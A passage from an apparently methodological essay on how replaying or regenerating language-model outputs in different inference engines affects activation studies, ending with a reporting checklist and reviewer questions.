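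### How much an undisclosed rerun matters

An undisclosed replay usually introduces a small numerical error, but if the text was regenerated without disclosure, the analysis may describe a different text. Pape and colleagues measured both differences in one experiment, comparing the results of running five models in Transformers with those from five other engines. They used float16 weights, greedy decoding and one request at a time.

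While the texts still matched, most engines gave the top token nearly the same log-probability as Transformers, typically differing by less than 0.01, or about 1 per cent of the probability. The differences were larger for reasoning models. The measurement covers only tokens before the first mismatch, so it may understate the differences between engines. Pape and colleagues also compared the engines at every layer boundary and found that small differences accumulated from layer to layer rather than coming from any single layer.

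The generated texts differed much more. On a set of hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's output in Ollama diverged from its output in Transformers as early as the 12th token. In Ollama, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters gave a different final answer to 27 per cent of school-level maths problems, and its answers to the science questions were more than 9,000 tokens shorter on average. The same reasoning model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines, so a researcher who regenerates refusals in another engine may get more or fewer of them.

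Ollama's handling of prompts and repeated tokens, more than rounding, caused the most extreme results. Ollama added a start token to prompts that the researchers had already formatted, and by default it penalised tokens that had appeared before. Removing the extra token raised Llama's accuracy on the maths problems by 8.3 points, and switching off the penalty raised the reasoning model's accuracy by 11.7 points.

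Like other sampling settings, the default penalty affects a regeneration but not a replay of the logged tokens. The extra start token, also a default, affects both, and a replay from the saved text would leave it out.

Papers that list only the settings their authors chose would omit both defaults. The game study reports leaving the repetition penalty unset in Ollama. If the version of Ollama it used applied the default that Pape and colleagues found, the original games had a penalty that the second program may have lacked.

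An incomplete prompt can distort an analysis more than a change of engine. In another control experiment, Gressel and colleagues replaced the user's message with a neutral placeholder but kept the system prompt and the original answer. Their reader then recovered 44 per cent of the instructions instead of 77. For prompts that gave the model a hidden objective, the share fell from 65 to 23 per cent. The reader was not trained on such activations, which probably explains part of the drop. Still, a researcher who replays an answer from a log without the full prompt accidentally makes much the same change.

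The table sets out what could be wrong if a paper does not disclose its design.

| Undisclosed design | Likely error | Claims most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Live capture | None for the recorded run | Claims about servers that run without the recording tool |
| Pass over a fixed prompt | Rounding | Ranked lists, weak features and near-ties |
| Replay from tokens | Rounding, and different experts in some models | The same, and studies of single experts |
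| Replay from text | Rounding, shifted tokens and missing context | Claims about a particular position, or about hidden parts of the prompt |
| Regeneration | Activations from another answer | Any claim about what happened inside the model during the original answer |

Differences between reruns have little effect on studies of fixed prompts, since fewer than one in 1,000 probe classifications at the prompt changed in Khatri's tests. The random seed used to train a probe probably matters more. In additional tests by Kramár and colleagues on Gemma-2-9B, the best of 100 seeds gave an AUC that was on average 0.011 higher than a typical seed's. Changing the batch or precision changed AUC by at most 0.0005 in Khatri's study, although that study used different models and tasks.

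Chen and colleagues' ranked feature pairs are an exception because they changed with the type of GPU. The researchers now produce both sides of every comparison on the same type of GPU and record the GPU and library versions for each job.

### Findings that average over many outputs

Many researchers would reply that their findings do not depend on any single answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, describes a persona vector as the difference between the average activations of two groups of answers. The vector represents a character trait, and can be used to monitor the trait or to steer the model towards or away from it. If rounding adds an independent error to each activation, the error of an average over $n$ answers shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so noise of 1 per cent in each activation becomes 0.1 per cent in an average of 100.

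This defence is sound for rounding. It also works for regeneration if the researcher sorts the new answers by their content. The activations and labels then belong to the same text, and the result describes the model's behaviour in the second program.

It fails when the labels come from the original answers and the activations from regenerated ones. Let $\mu_R$ be the average activation for refusals and $\mu_H$ the average for helpful answers. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers labelled as refusals are refusals again in the second run, while a share $q$ of those labelled as helpful have turned into refusals. If the averages for each kind of answer are otherwise the same in both groups, the measured difference is

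$$\big(p\mu_R + (1-p)\mu_H\big) - \big(q\mu_R + (1-q)\mu_H\big) = (p - q)(\mu_R - \mu_H).$$

If the model nearly always treats a given prompt the same way, $p$ might be 0.95 and $q$ 0.05. The measured vector then has the right direction and 90 per cent of the right length, which is good enough for most purposes. But suppose all the answers are to the programmer's question, which the model refuses 40 per cent of the time. A new random answer does not depend on the old label, so $p$ and $q$ are both 0.4 and the difference is zero, which collecting more answers would not change.

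Averaging also does not remove an error that is the same in every run. Pape and colleagues make this point about benchmarks: repeated runs show how much one engine varies but cannot remove a systematic difference between engines. Subtracting one group's average from another's largely cancels such an error if both groups went through the same program. If the refusals ran in vLLM and the helpful answers in Transformers, the result would include the difference between the programs as well as the difference between the behaviours.

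Rerunning a model in a different engine is more likely to change a conclusion when the effect is small. In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, Pape and colleagues found the same ranking of models as in Transformers, mostly because the models' scores were far apart. The exception was a pair with similar scores on a benchmark of 198 science questions. Qwen3-4B led a distilled DeepSeek model by 35.9 to 33.3 per cent in Transformers, but in LMDeploy, another engine, it trailed by 35.4 to 35.9 per cent, a margin of one question. A small difference between two groups of activations could change sign in the same way.

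Even a good persona vector, computed from thousands of regenerated answers, can't explain the programmer's refusal without the activations of that refusal.

### What to report

Most proposed reporting standards deal with the outputs of language models. In July 2026, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues proposed a standard in *Randomness In Large Language Models* for articles that use models to produce research data, such as sentiment labels for company filings. They conclude that researchers should treat outputs as draws from a distribution. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* has similar aims.

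Treating outputs as random samples is right for a study of how often the model refuses, but a paper about one refusal has to identify the exact output and describe both the original run and any rerun.

For models that researchers run themselves, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the engine and its version, the exact model file, the precision, the hardware, the decoding settings, how the chat template is handled and any relevant optimizations. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), which does not study activations, reports most of this in only a few lines, including vLLM 0.23.0, bfloat16, the GPU model and the use of one GPU per copy of the model. It also states that its greedy outputs depend on the batch.

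Applied to activation studies, these proposals suggest the following checklist.

1. State whether the activations come from live capture, a replay from tokens, a replay from text, a regeneration or a pass over fixed text.
2. For each run, give the engine and version, the GPU type and number, the precision, the batch settings and whether prefix caching was on.
3. Identify the exact weights, any adapter and the quantization used in each run.
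4. Explain how the text got from one program to the other, including the chat template, start tokens and hidden reasoning.
5. Give the sampling settings, including the defaults that nobody changed.
6. Report how well the runs agree, with the mean and largest log-probability gap and the noise floor.
7. Release the token numbers, labels and scores for each example, and state how many examples failed the checks.

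A sufficient description of a replay could read as follows, with invented figures: "We generated 2,000 answers with vLLM 0.23.0 in bfloat16 on one H100 and stored all token IDs. We replayed them in Transformers 5.12.1 in bfloat16 on the same GPU. The mean absolute log-probability gap was 0.02 and the largest was 0.6. We excluded 14 answers with gaps above our limit." Sampling and caching settings could go in an appendix.

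A reviewer who finds no such description could ask the authors these questions.

- Did the labels and the activations come from the same tokens?
- If the model wrote new answers for the activation analysis, did anyone label them again?
- Did both sides of each comparison run on the same software and type of GPU?
- Is the reported effect larger than the difference between two runs that should be identical?
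- Does any conclusion concern a single answer, and if so, how closely did the replay match it?
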